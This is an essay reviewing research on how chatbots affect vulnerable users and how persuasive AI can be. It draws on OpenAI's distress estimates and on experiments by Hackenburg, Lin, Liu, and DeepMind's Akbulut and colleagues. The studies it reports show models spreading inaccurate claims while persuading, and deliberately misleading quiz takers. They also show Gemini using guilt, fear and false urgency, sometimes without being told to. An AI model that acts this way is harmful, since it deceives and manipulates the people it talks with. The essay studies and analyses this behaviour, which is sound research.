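Suppose the outcome is distress on a scale from 0 to 100. "AI" is 1 for people who use a chatbot and 0 for people who don't, and "trait" is 1 for lonely people and 0 for everyone else. The invented averages below are what a randomised trial might find.

| | Without the AI | With the AI | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
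| Not lonely | 20 | 22 | 2 |
| Lonely | 50 | 58 | 8 |

Here *a* is 20, the distress of people who are not lonely and don't use the chatbot. The chatbot adds 2 points for people who aren't lonely, so *b* is 2. Among people who don't use the chatbot, loneliness adds 30 points, so *c* is 30. The chatbot raises distress by 8 points in lonely people and 2 in the others, so *d* is the difference, 6. Only *d* shows that lonely people are more vulnerable to the chatbot. It makes loneliness a moderator, a variable that changes the size of a treatment's effect. A product that harmed everyone equally, as the universal view might suggest, would have a large *b* and a *d* of zero.

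A survey of only users would find average distress of 22 and 58, a gap of 36 points. Thirty of those points have nothing to do with the chatbot and would remain if *d* were zero, so the gap does not show that the chatbot is terrible for lonely people.

Adding people who don't use the chatbot is of limited help, because lonely people may be more likely to choose it. Suppose 60% of users are lonely but only 20% of non-users are. Average distress is then 43.6 among users and 26 among non-users, a gap of 17.6 points. The chatbot caused only 5.6 of those points, and the other 12 arise because more of the users were lonely to begin with.

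Published findings can be misread in the same way. The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* describes research by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which combined a survey of more than 4,000 users with a month-long study of 981 people recruited to use ChatGPT daily. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This correlation doesn't show that heavy use harmed them, and it doesn't give a value for *d*.

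Randomised trials can estimate *d*, but they need many participants to do it precisely. *d* is a difference between two differences, so it includes the random error in all four averages. With four groups of equal size and similar spread, its standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is twice that of the AI's average effect. Halving a standard error takes four times as many people, so a trial just large enough to measure the average effect will usually be too small to show who is most affected. Even a precise estimate of *d* wouldn't prove that loneliness itself was responsible, because nobody can assign people to be lonely, and lonely people may also be poorer or sleep worse.

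The answer also depends on the outcome that researchers choose. Suppose a chatbot raises everyone's distress score by 6 points, and people who score above 55 need treatment. The average lonely person goes from 50 to 56 and now needs treatment, while the average person who isn't lonely goes from 20 to 26 and doesn't. Although *d* is zero when the outcome is measured in points, lonely users are clearly more vulnerable when it is measured by how many people come to need treatment, which is probably the measure a doctor would care about.

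### Rare conditions among many users

Some of the most worrying conditions are rare, but even a rare condition affects many people when a product has hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated the share of ChatGPT's weekly users who show signs of serious trouble. The last column below applies those shares to 800 million weekly users, the figure OpenAI's chief executive had recently reported, according to Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis*.

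| Sign | Share of weekly users | People per week |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

If the same shares applied to the 1.2 billion weekly users of November 2026, they would come to 840,000, 1.8 million and 1.8 million people. But those shares may well not apply. OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods and users changed.

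These figures are easy to misreport. OpenAI also published shares of *messages*, which are much smaller (0.01% for psychosis or mania and 0.03% for emotional attachment). The rows can't be added together because some users appear in more than one. Platformer wrote of 560,000 people "showing signs of psychosis or mania", omitting OpenAI's word "possible".

That word matters because detecting rare conditions produces many false alarms. Suppose 500 of every million users show signs of psychosis, and a detector finds 450 of them. If it also wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others, it adds about 1,000 people who are well. Fewer than a third of those flagged would have the condition, and the estimate would be nearly three times the true number. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives, but it gives no error rates. Its count could also be too low, since people may be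 ill without writing anything that reveals it. A chatbot would have the same problem recognising the rarer situations that Xu and colleagues describe.

OpenAI's estimates count people in trouble, but we don't know how those people would have been without ChatGPT. We therefore can't work out *b* or *d* from the estimates, or conclude that ChatGPT made anyone ill. Even a small effect could matter, though. If ChatGPT's replies made things worse for 1% of the 560,000, that would be 5,600 people in a week.

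Ordinary trials would be unlikely to detect such an effect. At OpenAI's estimated rate, a random sample of 981 ChatGPT users would include, on average, fewer than one person with possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Finding 100 such people would take a sample of about 143,000. Researchers could instead recruit patients through clinics, but couldn't ethically expose them to a chatbot expected to make them worse.

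## How people respond to an AI's arguments and emotional pressure

Several teams have studied persuasion by asking thousands of volunteers to discuss politics or money with a chatbot, and most found that the chatbot changed some minds. It is harder to tell whether people were weighing its arguments or responding to something else, such as its confident tone.

### Two routes to persuasion

The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo described two routes to persuasion in their elaboration likelihood model, developed in the 1980s. "Elaboration" means thinking about the content of a message. People tend to take the central route when they care about an issue and have time to think, comparing the arguments with what they already know. When they are tired, distracted or uninterested, they tend to take the peripheral route and rely on cues such as the speaker's expertise, confidence or popularity.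 Most people use both routes to some degree.

Experimenters can tell which route people are taking by varying the arguments and the cues separately. In 1981 Petty, Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman told students that their university might introduce a difficult final exam. The students heard either strong or weak arguments for it, supposedly from either an expert commission or a high-school class. The quality of the arguments mattered most when the exam would start the next year, but students paid more attention to who was speaking when it was ten years away.

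Neither the central nor the peripheral route to persuasion corresponds neatly to manipulation. Someone who weighs the arguments carefully, as in the central route, can still be misled by false evidence. Trusting a cardiologist about chest pain relies on a cue, as in the peripheral route, but is usually wise. The distinction is still useful because it predicts what would make an AI more persuasive and how long the effects should last. Attitudes formed by the central route tend to be more durable.

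### Nineteen models and 707 political issues

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, had 19 language models argue with British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, chatted with a model that was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The average chat lasted seven turns and nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The preprint describes 76,977 participants, but these are responses from 42,357 people, some of whom took part in more than one of the three experiments.

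In the average condition, the conversation moved people 9.4 points towards the model's side. The table lists the main factors that changed this figure and what happened to the share of the model's claims that were accurate.

| Change | Persuasion (points) | Accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | +1.6 | Higher, if later training was the same |
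| Training on about 9,000 persuasive conversations | +0.3 (could be chance) | +4.9 |
| Choosing replies with a persuasion reward model | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | −16 (GPT-4o of March 2025) |

Larger models were more persuasive, but the later training companies give them could matter more. The two versions of GPT-4o were probably about the same size, yet they differed in persuasiveness by more than the 3.2-point gain predicted for a model trained with a hundred times more computing power.

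The reward model in the third row predicted how much each of at least 12 possible replies would change the person's mind, and the system sent the one with the highest prediction. The gain of 2.3 points was for models that anyone can download. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points, perhaps because their possible replies were too alike. The method made a small downloadable model about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so people who want a persuasive AI don't necessarily need a large company's help.

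The researchers also compared eight sets of instructions. Models told to provide facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques that had worked for human campaigners did worse than the simple instruction to be persuasive: moral reframing, which ties a policy to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which starts by drawing out the listener's own views.

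Persuasion increased by about 0.3 points with each checkable claim a model made. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion between conditions, and 75% among commercial models. When told to use facts, the March 2025 GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise, but the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. An AI system checked the claims, and its ratings on a sample agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

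The most persuasive combination of settings raised the effect to 15.9 points, and to 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed. These conversations contained almost seven inaccurate claims on average (30% of 22.5 claims), compared with about one (16% of 5.6) in the average conversation.

### Facts as arguments or facts as cues

A long list of facts can act as a cue, persuading people who don't evaluate the facts themselves. In 1984 Petty and Cacioppo found that people with little stake in an issue were more persuaded by a larger number of arguments even when the arguments were weak. Someone who hears 25 claims about rail policy in nine minutes can't examine each of them, and may conclude that anyone who knows so much is probably right. So although facts worked better than psychological techniques, AI may not be persuading by the central route alone.

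Researchers would need to vary the quality of the claims while keeping their number constant to separate the two explanations. Hackenburg and colleagues came closest when they told one model to make up information. It was no more persuasive than the same model told to use facts, which suggests that false claims aren't more persuasive just because they're false. But the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, too little to show whether people would notice much worse evidence.

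Experiments on whether conversation makes people think harder have also given mixed results. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages designed to encourage elaboration were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. In Hackenburg and colleagues' much larger study, a 200-word message from GPT-4.5 moved people 6.9 points, and a conversation with it moved them 3.6 points more. But conversations also leave room for more claims, so the extra persuasion may not come from deeper thought.

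Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested the role of facts by having an AI argue without them. They randomly assigned people in three countries to talk with an AI that supported one of the two leading candidates in a national election. The table shows how many more people said they would vote for a candidate after talking with the AI supporting that candidate instead of the one supporting the rival.

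| Election | Candidate | Increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Kamala Harris | 3.1 |
| | Donald Trump | 2.2 |
| Canada, 2025 | Mark Carney | 8.4 |
| | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 |
| Poland, 2025 (first round) | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 |
| | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 |

The figures compare the effects of two AIs supporting opposing candidates, so the effect of one conversation compared with none would be smaller. In the United States, support for Harris rose by 2.1 points during a conversation with the AI supporting her, and support for Trump rose by 1.4 points during a conversation with the AI supporting him. Lin and colleagues describe the effects on candidate preference as larger than the usual effects of video advertising. A commentary in *Science*, *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, called AI "effectively—although not extraordinarily—persuasive".

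In Canada, when the researchers told the AI to avoid facts and evidence, Poilievre's gain of 9.8 points shrank by 6.9. The same instruction made no significant difference to the gains for Carney or either Polish candidate, so the AI could also win votes without facts. Lin and colleagues found that in all three countries, models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, quoted in Nature Asia (2025), worry that such persuasion could spread "uneven inaccuracies" even when the models are told to be truthful.

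Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and being in a study gave them a reason to keep talking. It isn't clear how many people would sit through a detailed political argument with a chatbot in their own time.

### Against paid human persuaders

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested persuasion with a quiz, because quiz answers, unlike political opinions, can be marked right or wrong. In the first of two studies, 1,242 people either took the quiz or acted as persuaders. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers to ten questions, each with two options. Some worked alone, while others chatted with a partner who argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. The partner was either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid for successful persuasion.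 Quiz takers knew only that the partner could be a human or an AI and might not be helpful.

| Partner | Correct answers when the partner argued for the right one | Correct answers when the partner argued for the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |

People working alone got 70.2% right. Claude was better than the paid humans at both helping and misleading people, but most people still chose the right answer when it argued for the wrong one. In the second study, DeepSeek v3 had no significant advantage over humans overall, but it was better at misleading people. That comparison is weaker because it reuses the human persuaders from the first study.

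Claude's advantage over human persuaders also shrank as the quiz went on. At first, Claude was about 13 percentage points better at getting people to choose its answer, but this lead fell by about a point with each question. Almost all of the decline came from questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. After quiz takers had stayed at least 80% confident in a correct answer despite Claude's arguments against it, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. The same experience with a human partner made almost no difference.

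The transcripts suggest that sounding confident helped Claude persuade people. Claude wrote an average of 70 words in each chat, compared with 14 for the humans, and used more extreme words such as "completely" and "totally". Liu and colleagues tested five language features together, and only the extreme words helped to explain why Claude was more persuasive. This evidence is tentative, because nobody randomly varied the wording, and DeepSeek used such words even more often but was less persuasive.

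### Google DeepMind's nine studies

In March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind told Gemini 3 Pro to use a list of manipulative tactics and then measured how often it did. None of the experiments described above did this. Their nine studies involved 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, and covered public policy, finance and health.

In the finance studies, participants divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. They then discussed the choice with the AI, which was secretly promoting one of the funds, and divided the money again. In the health studies they chose between two invented food supplements, and in the policy studies they gave their view of a real proposal. About a third of participants talked with an AI instructed to use particular manipulative tactics. Another third talked with one that had the same kind of hidden goal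 but wasn't instructed to manipulate, and was told not to deceive people or invent misinformation.

The remaining third of participants turned over information cards, which were also slanted. In finance, for example, three cards praised one fund and three criticised the other. The comparison therefore shows the effect of a conversation with an AI relative to one-sided written information, rather than to balanced information or no information.

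The researchers counted people who started out against the AI's position as having "flipped" if they crossed the midpoint of the scale. They counted people who were neutral or already agreed as having "strengthened" their belief if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for instance from 60 to 80.

Participants could also sign a petition or ask to speak to an adviser, and they could risk real money. In the policy studies, they could donate part of their bonus to a campaign group. In the health studies, they could give up part of it for a trial of the supplement. In the finance studies, they could keep an extra bonus or invest it, with a chance that it would double or halve. The researchers revealed at the end that the campaign groups and investments were invented.

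The table gives odds ratios relative to the cards, with 1 meaning no difference. An asterisk marks a result whose 95% confidence interval excludes 1.

| Outcome | AI's instructions | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened belief | Manipulate | 1.46* | 4.76* | 1.04 |
| | Goal only | 1.39* | 3.53* | 0.73* |
| Flipped belief | Manipulate | 2.10* | 3.44* | 1.42* |
| | Goal only | 1.83* | 3.05* | 0.79 |
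| Petition or advice | Manipulate | 1.34* | 1.20 | 1.07 |
| | Goal only | 1.25* | 1.16 | 1.05 |
| Money | Manipulate | 1.25 | 1.52* | 1.16 |
| | Goal only | 1.25 | 1.38* | 1.02 |

The largest effects were in finance, where 35% of the people who read cards flipped, compared with 62% and 65% in the two AI groups. This may be partly because few people have firm views about two funds they have just heard of. But the odds ratios also depend on how well the cards worked. The manipulative AI strengthened belief in a larger share of people in health (59%) than in finance (49%), but its odds ratio in health was close to 1 because the cards there strengthened belief in 58% of people. In finance, the cards did so in only 17%.

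The health cards looked like reviews from people who had tried the supplements, which may have made them more convincing. Participants also found the AI less knowledgeable and more repetitive on health than on the other subjects, possibly because of its safety training.

The behavioural results are harder to interpret as harm. Asking for a professional adviser before investing is sensible. Participants who invested their bonus put it into the strategy they had chosen, whether or not the AI preferred it, so the rise in investing from 52% to about 60% may reflect greater confidence more than obedience. In the policy studies, 12% of people who read cards donated money, compared with 15% in each AI group, a difference that could be due to chance.

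Results in India also differed significantly from those in the United Kingdom or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. In policy and health, Indian participants were more likely to commit money or take a step such as signing a petition, even though their beliefs strengthened less often. Findings about British adults, including Hackenburg and colleagues', may therefore be a poor guide to how people respond in other countries.

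### Why more pressure did not reliably persuade more

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish between propensity, how often an AI uses manipulative tactics, and efficacy, how often people change their beliefs or behaviour as a result. To measure propensity, they had another AI model search the policy conversations for eight cues, including appeals to guilt or fear, false urgency and pressure to conform. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies from the AI told to manipulate. It also found them in 8.8% of replies from the AI given only the goal, so a model may use emotional pressure without being told to.

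The first AI used these cues more than three times as often, but it was not significantly more persuasive on policy. About 49% of its opponents flipped, compared with 46% for the other AI, though the samples were too small to rule out a real difference of several points. The instruction to manipulate did improve some results in finance and health. In health, for example, it raised the share of people who flipped from 41% to 55%. But the researchers didn't count cues in those subjects, because they had tested their detector only on policy.

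More cues might not mean more persuasion, partly because some cues may put people off. Conversations containing appeals to guilt or fear tended to produce less change, while those containing attacks on another group, or attempts to cast doubt on the people and institutions around the user, tended to produce more. Adding all the cues together could hide both patterns.

These correlations don't prove that appeals to guilt backfire. An AI might try guilt only after someone has rejected its other arguments, so the person's resistance would have led to the appeal. Emotional appeals may also take the place of facts, and giving facts was the best strategy in Hackenburg and colleagues' study.

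The cue counts are also uncertain. The detector correctly classified about 95% of clear examples but only 57% of a set of difficult ones, and human raters often disagreed with it and with experts.

Even if the counts were perfect, the efficacy measure would include people who changed their minds for good reasons, such as learning that a fund holding 500 companies spreads risk. Akbulut and colleagues therefore call it "persuasive" efficacy. In the policy studies, about 70% of the manipulative AI's replies contained none of the eight cues.

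Comparing the two AI groups comes closer to isolating the effect of manipulation, but only one of the AIs was instructed not to deceive, so the two AIs may have differed in honesty as well as emotional pressure. A better trial would give two groups the same facts and add appeals to guilt or fear for only one of them.

### Are people hard to fool?

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much less gullible than most of us think. He reasons from evolution that if listeners had often been worse off for believing what others told them, they would have stopped listening, so communication could survive only if people were good at filtering it. He calls this filtering open vigilance. People compare a claim with what they already believe, judge the arguments for it, and consider whether the speaker is competent and means well. When they are unsure,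 they tend to keep their existing view. As evidence, he cites the poor record of propaganda and political campaigns at changing minds.

Several of the AI results fit this account. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, facts and evidence persuaded people more than techniques such as moral reframing did. Quiz takers trusted Claude less once they had confidently rejected its advice, and most attempts to mislead them failed. In the DeepMind policy studies, the AI changed people's beliefs much more often than their donations.

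Other results are harder for Mercier to explain. People became easier to persuade as the models' claims became less accurate, so any checking they did failed to screen out the false ones. Claude also reduced the share of correct answers from 70% to 55% among people who had money at stake and knew that their partner might be unhelpful.

Mercier could reply that the experiments took away people's usual defences. Quiz takers couldn't search the web, and participants in the DeepMind studies couldn't leave the browser window. Neither group had friends on hand to ask, or much reason to suspect a research study of lying to them. That is a reasonable objection to treating the exact figures as forecasts, but many people also use chatbots alone and without checking the answers.

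Vigilance seems to work best when people already know something about the subject. The quiz takers who became wary of Claude were confident they knew the right answer. Someone choosing between unfamiliar investments has no such knowledge to rely on, and may not learn for years whether the advice was bad. The evidence supports Mercier against the idea that an AI can talk anyone into anything, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that people can reliably detect errors made by a fluent, well-informed speaker.

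### When some of the facts are false

Changing one's mind in response to evidence is what a reasonable person should do, and someone who ignored 20 relevant facts would be stubborn. But the AIs in these experiments were advocates, choosing facts to support a position they had been assigned. How far a listener should move depends on how easily an advocate could have found such facts if the position were wrong. In Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief,

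$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{these facts} \mid \text{good policy})}{P(\text{these facts} \mid \text{bad policy})}$$

Suppose someone thinks a policy is equally likely to be good or bad, and then hears 20 points in its favour. A balanced adviser might offer such a list for 80% of good policies and 20% of bad ones. The list would then be four times as likely for a good policy as for a bad one, so the listener should become 80% confident that the policy is good. An AI advocate might produce such a list for 95% of good policies and 90% of bad ones. The list would then be only about 1.06 times as likely for a good policy, so the listener's confidence should rise only to 51%.

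This calculation treats the facts as interchangeable, but a single decisive one, such as a reliable trial showing that the policy works, should move people a lot regardless of who mentions it. The calculation still shows why the number of facts is poor evidence when they take almost no effort to produce. A human who can cite 25 figures about rail policy has probably studied it, whereas a language model can produce as many for either side.

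False claims make the problem worse. If 30% of the claims are inaccurate and listeners can't tell which, they should give each one less weight, but they don't know the error rate. In the experiments, models tended to be least accurate when they were most persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that inaccurate claims persuaded better than accurate ones after accounting for the total number of claims. The more likely explanation for the pattern is that models pushed to supply more facts run short of accurate ones.

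Being moved by facts becomes a weakness when people take the quantity of facts as a sign of quality, especially on subjects where they can't check them. Whether the AI is manipulating them depends on the definition of manipulation, but they can end up with false beliefs even if it never flatters or frightens them.

### How long the effects last

Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed participants a month after two sets of conversations with GPT-4o and found that 36% and 42% of the original effects on their views remained, so a 10-point shift would have shrunk to about 4 points. A summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* reports that roughly a third of the effect in the election experiments lasted more than a month.

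In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about a fifth, and the effect showed no sign of fading after two months. It may have lasted because the AI answered the particular evidence that each person found convincing, and because people are less likely to encounter new arguments for an obscure conspiracy theory than for a political party.

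Under the elaboration likelihood model, the lasting part of these effects would come from careful thought. That is plausible, but none of the follow-ups compared people who had weighed the arguments with people who had relied on cues. The fading of these effects matters less when people act soon after the conversation, because someone who votes or invests that afternoon can't undo the decision a month later.

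Researchers know much less about emotional pressure. Akbulut and colleagues measured its effects only immediately afterwards, then told participants about the deception, as research ethics required. Most of the experiments also involved only one conversation. Quiz takers grew warier of Claude over ten questions, but they had repeated chances to catch it arguing for a wrong answer. Someone who talks to the same chatbot every day about matters they can't check might instead come to trust it more.

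## Whether some people are easier to persuade

An average shift of ten points could mean that everyone moved ten points, or that one person in five moved fifty and the rest didn't move. Even in the second case, the people who moved may not be persuadable in general, since they may just not know much about that subject. As a trait, persuadability would be a lasting tendency to change one's beliefs or behaviour more than other people do in response to the same attempt. Someone with this trait should be easy to move on pensions as well as climate policy, by flattery as well as statistics, and next month as well as today.

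### One trait or several

The psychologist Robert Cialdini sorted common persuasive tactics into a few principles, such as citing an authority, pointing to what other people do, and warning that something is scarce. Two experiments in *Heterogeneity in the effects of online persuasion* (2012) tested whether the same people respond to all of them. In the first, 179 students rated science fiction novels. Some books came with a message using one of these three tactics, such as "Over a million copies sold!", and others with a neutral message.

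The researchers compared three statistical models of the ratings. The first assumed that a tactic works equally well on everyone, and the second allowed people to differ only in their overall persuadability. The third allowed each person to respond differently to each tactic, and it fitted best. The effects of the tactics were moderately correlated, so there was something like general persuadability, but it didn't explain many of the differences between students. Some students liked a book more when told it was popular and less when told that experts recommended it. Telling students that a book was popular raised ratings on average, but the estimated effect was negative for 41% of them. Many of those estimates were very uncertain, but 13% of students had an effect clearly below zero.

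In the second experiment, 70 students used a mock online bookshop once a week for three weeks. The differences between students largely persisted, so passing moods can't account for them. However, the students only rated books, and someone who is easily persuaded about a novel may not be easy to persuade about politics.

### Asking people how persuadable they are

Maurits Kaptein and colleagues developed a questionnaire, the Susceptibility to Persuasion Scale, around Cialdini's original six principles. People rate how far they agree with statements like these:

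| Principle | Sample item |
|---|---|
| Reciprocity | "When I receive a gift I feel obliged to return a gift" |
| Commitment | "Once I have committed to do something I will surely do it" |
| Social proof | "I often rely on other people to know what I should do" |
| Liking | "When I like someone I am more inclined to believe him or her" |
| Authority | "I am very inclined to listen to authority figures" |
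| Scarcity | "Products that are hard to get represent a special value" |

Early results were promising. Kaptein, Markopoulos and colleagues (2009), in *Can you be persuaded?*, found that people's susceptibility scores were related to whether they complied with a persuasive request. In *Adaptive persuasive systems* (2012), 73 people spent two weeks receiving text messages that encouraged them to snack less. Messages that matched a person's susceptibility scores reduced snacking more than random or deliberately mismatched ones.

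A later test, *Exploring susceptibility measures to persuasion*, was less encouraging. After answering the questionnaire, 302 online workers saw one of seven messages inviting them to take an optional personality test, and about 53% took it. For the five principles the researchers could check, a high score did not predict compliance with the message based on that principle. Each comparison involved only 32 to 59 people, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. But people with high scores for social proof, scarcity or unity (a seventh principle, based on shared identity) were slightly more likely to comply whichever message they saw. The questionnaire may partly measure a general readiness to say yes, which would affect both people's answers and their response to a request.

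Modic, Anderson and Palomäki (2018), in *We will make you like our research*, used a broader questionnaire, StP-II. It has 54 items on ten subscales, most of which don't mention persuasion. The subscales measure traits such as self-control, thinking ahead, the search for intense experiences, attitudes to advertising, the wish to own unusual things, and need for cognition, which is the enjoyment of effortful thinking. The standard questionnaire for need for cognition asks, for example, whether people prefer complex problems to simple ones.

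Modic and colleagues mainly wanted to predict who falls for scams. They gave StP-II to 6,609 people recruited through the BBC Future website and asked about ten kinds of scam, such as fake lottery wins. Overall scores explained about 5% of the variation in how believable people had found the scams, but were less useful for predicting who had lost something to one. After the researchers accounted for whether people had believed and answered a scam, only the wish for uniqueness still predicted a loss at the usual 5% significance level, and each extra point was associated with just 7% higher odds of a loss.

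Both questionnaires rely on people to describe themselves, which is hard to do accurately. To rate how readily they listen to authority figures, people have to recall times when an authority influenced them, which they may not have noticed, and guess how they compare with others. Someone who is proud of being independent may deny a tendency that their friends can see, and someone who has just lost money to a scammer may judge their own self-control harshly because of the loss. The bookshop experiments avoided this problem by measuring how ratings changed when a tactic was present. When the researchers also gave the students questionnaires on personality and need for cognition, the answers explained only a small part of the differences.

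StP-II scores were also only weakly and inconsistently related to how far AI persuaded people in three of the experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). Participants answered more accurately and confidently in fields where they said they had more experience, but those with more experience were no better at resisting arguments about physics, logic or probability.

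### Four weeks of conversations

*LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) reports on Talk2AI, a study in which 770 Italian adults each talked with a chatbot four times, a week apart, in spring 2025. The researchers randomly assigned each person to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 or a small model from the French company Mistral. Each person discussed either climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics, and kept the same subject every week. They started by writing at least 50 words about their own view and then exchanged ten messages with the chatbot. During the first three rounds, the website offered them ready-made challenges, such as asking the chatbot whether it was sure.

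After each conversation, participants rated how strongly they held their original view, how much the conversation had changed their opinion and how human the chatbot seemed. The strength of their views changed little over the four weeks, and people who began very sure rarely became much less sure. Many still reported that the conversations had changed their opinion somewhat.

Carrillo and colleagues then tried to predict these reported changes from people's backgrounds, personalities and conversations. They measured success by explained variance, or $R^2$, which is 0 if the predictions are no better than guessing the average for everyone and 1 if they are perfect. A random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, reached 0.34. Its predictions were typically off by about 25 points on a 100-point scale, so it could identify groups that tended to report more change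 but predicted individual people's changes poorly.

A more conventional model reached 0.17, or 0.55 when it also allowed each participant to have their own usual level of reported change. The gap means that participants differed from one another consistently across weeks in ways the researchers' other measures didn't capture. Some of that difference may be persuadability, and some may be a habit of putting the slider in the same place. Because nobody switched subjects, we can't tell whether the people who changed their minds about climate change would also have done so about health.

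People who trusted AI more reported more change, and trust was the strongest predictor. People who were more agreeable, more extraverted or had a higher need for cognition also reported more change. These results don't justify the "only" in the paper's title. The study had no control group, so these traits may predict people's answers but not how much the chatbot influenced them. An agreeable person, for example, may call a conversation influential out of politeness. Participants also answered the questions about trust before every session, so by the second week their trust could have resulted from the earlier conversation.

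### Why people who enjoy thinking might be easier to move

People with a high need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy thinking, can be easier to persuade when an argument is good, because careful thought helps people recognise sound arguments as well as flawed ones. Under the elaboration likelihood model, they are more inclined to examine the content of a message, so strong arguments should persuade them more than they persuade other people, and weak ones less. They needn't be more or less persuadable overall.

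A chatbot that answers every objection in detail gives such people plenty to consider. They may also be quicker to notice that their opinion has shifted, or more willing to admit it. The chatbots' arguments were not always good. An automated classifier detected a logical fallacy in 14.5% of their messages, compared with 17% of the participants' messages.

In the 2026 experiments on physics, logic and probability, people with a *low* need for cognition seem to have been easier to persuade. The researchers suggest that resisting required working through fluent, dense counterarguments, and that these people were less willing to do so. Both findings could be right, because effort helps people resist when a question has a correct answer and the AI's argument contains a mistake to find. In an open-ended discussion of climate change, the same effort may equally lead people to agree. To test this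 explanation, researchers would need to give people with high and low need for cognition both strong and weak arguments from the same AI.

### Knowing about AI and using it

*Personalized Persuasion Through Conversational AI* (Xi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found mixed evidence on whether familiarity with AI protects people from persuasion. In the study, 813 people in China, most of them young, urban and college-educated, discussed genetically modified food with a chatbot built on DeepSeek V3. Their average attitude towards the food rose from 3.8 to 4.6 on a seven-point scale. Among the 556 people who were most sceptical about the food, those who rated their knowledge of AI more highly changed their attitudes more, but those who reported more experience of using AI changed theirs less.

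Xi and colleagues suggest that understanding AI makes people readier to trust it, whereas using it teaches them about its mistakes. This is plausible, but a simpler possible explanation is that people with less favourable views had more room to move. Among the sceptics, each extra point of AI knowledge went with an attitude 0.52 points lower before the conversation and 0.35 points lower afterwards. Each extra point of AI experience went with an attitude 0.64 points higher before and 0.42 points higher afterwards. In both cases the conversation narrowed an existing gap. The result for knowledge was also only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.042), and participants rated their own knowledge, so a high score may partly reflect overconfidence.

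### Whether tailored messages persuade more

If people respond to different things, a persuader should gain by adapting each message to its recipient. Researchers disagree about how much more persuasive this makes AI. In four studies with 1,788 people, summarised in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), Sandra Matz and colleagues (2024) found that personalised messages from ChatGPT were significantly more influential than generic ones. Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) ran debates with 820 people and found that when GPT-4 had basic demographic information about its opponent, the odds of a change of opinion were 81.7% higher than with a human debater.

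But Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts (2024) found no significant advantage for political messages tailored to demographic data. In the 19-model study by Hackenburg and colleagues, personalisation added less than one point on the 100-point scale. These studies gave the AI different information and measured different things:

| Study | What the AI knew | Compared with | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
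| Matz and colleagues | Psychological traits such as personality | Generic messages | How persuasive people found the message |
| Salvi and colleagues | Basic demographics | Human debaters | Change of opinion after a debate |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Demographics | Untailored AI messages | Political attitudes |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Opinions or background | Untailored AI conversations | Agreement with a political position |
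| Xi and colleagues | Demographics, views on risk, or both | Untailored chatbot | Attitude to genetically modified food |

The 81.7% figure, which sounds far larger than one point, doesn't measure the gain from tailoring alone. It combines the effect of debating GPT-4 instead of a human with the effect of GPT-4 having some information about its opponent.

Another difficulty is that Matz and colleagues mainly measured how persuasive people found the messages, and people may find a message persuasive without changing their minds. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) therefore treats the two as separate outcomes. It cites experiments on charitable giving in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality altered people's trust and empathy but didn't consistently alter their donations. Matz and colleagues did find that matched messages sometimes increased what people were willing to pay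 for a product, which is closer to a change in behaviour.

What the AI knows about a person also matters. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) reports Jacob Teeny and Matz's argument that tailoring a message to a characteristic shouldn't help if the person gives that characteristic no weight. A 40-year-old woman, for example, may not consider her age or sex when she thinks about rail policy. Xi and colleagues' results fit this argument only loosely. Telling the chatbot only people's demographics or only their views on risk made no significant difference, but telling it both added 0.19 points on the seven-point scale. Even without a profile, an AI can respond to the worries a person mentions in conversation, so a profile may add little.

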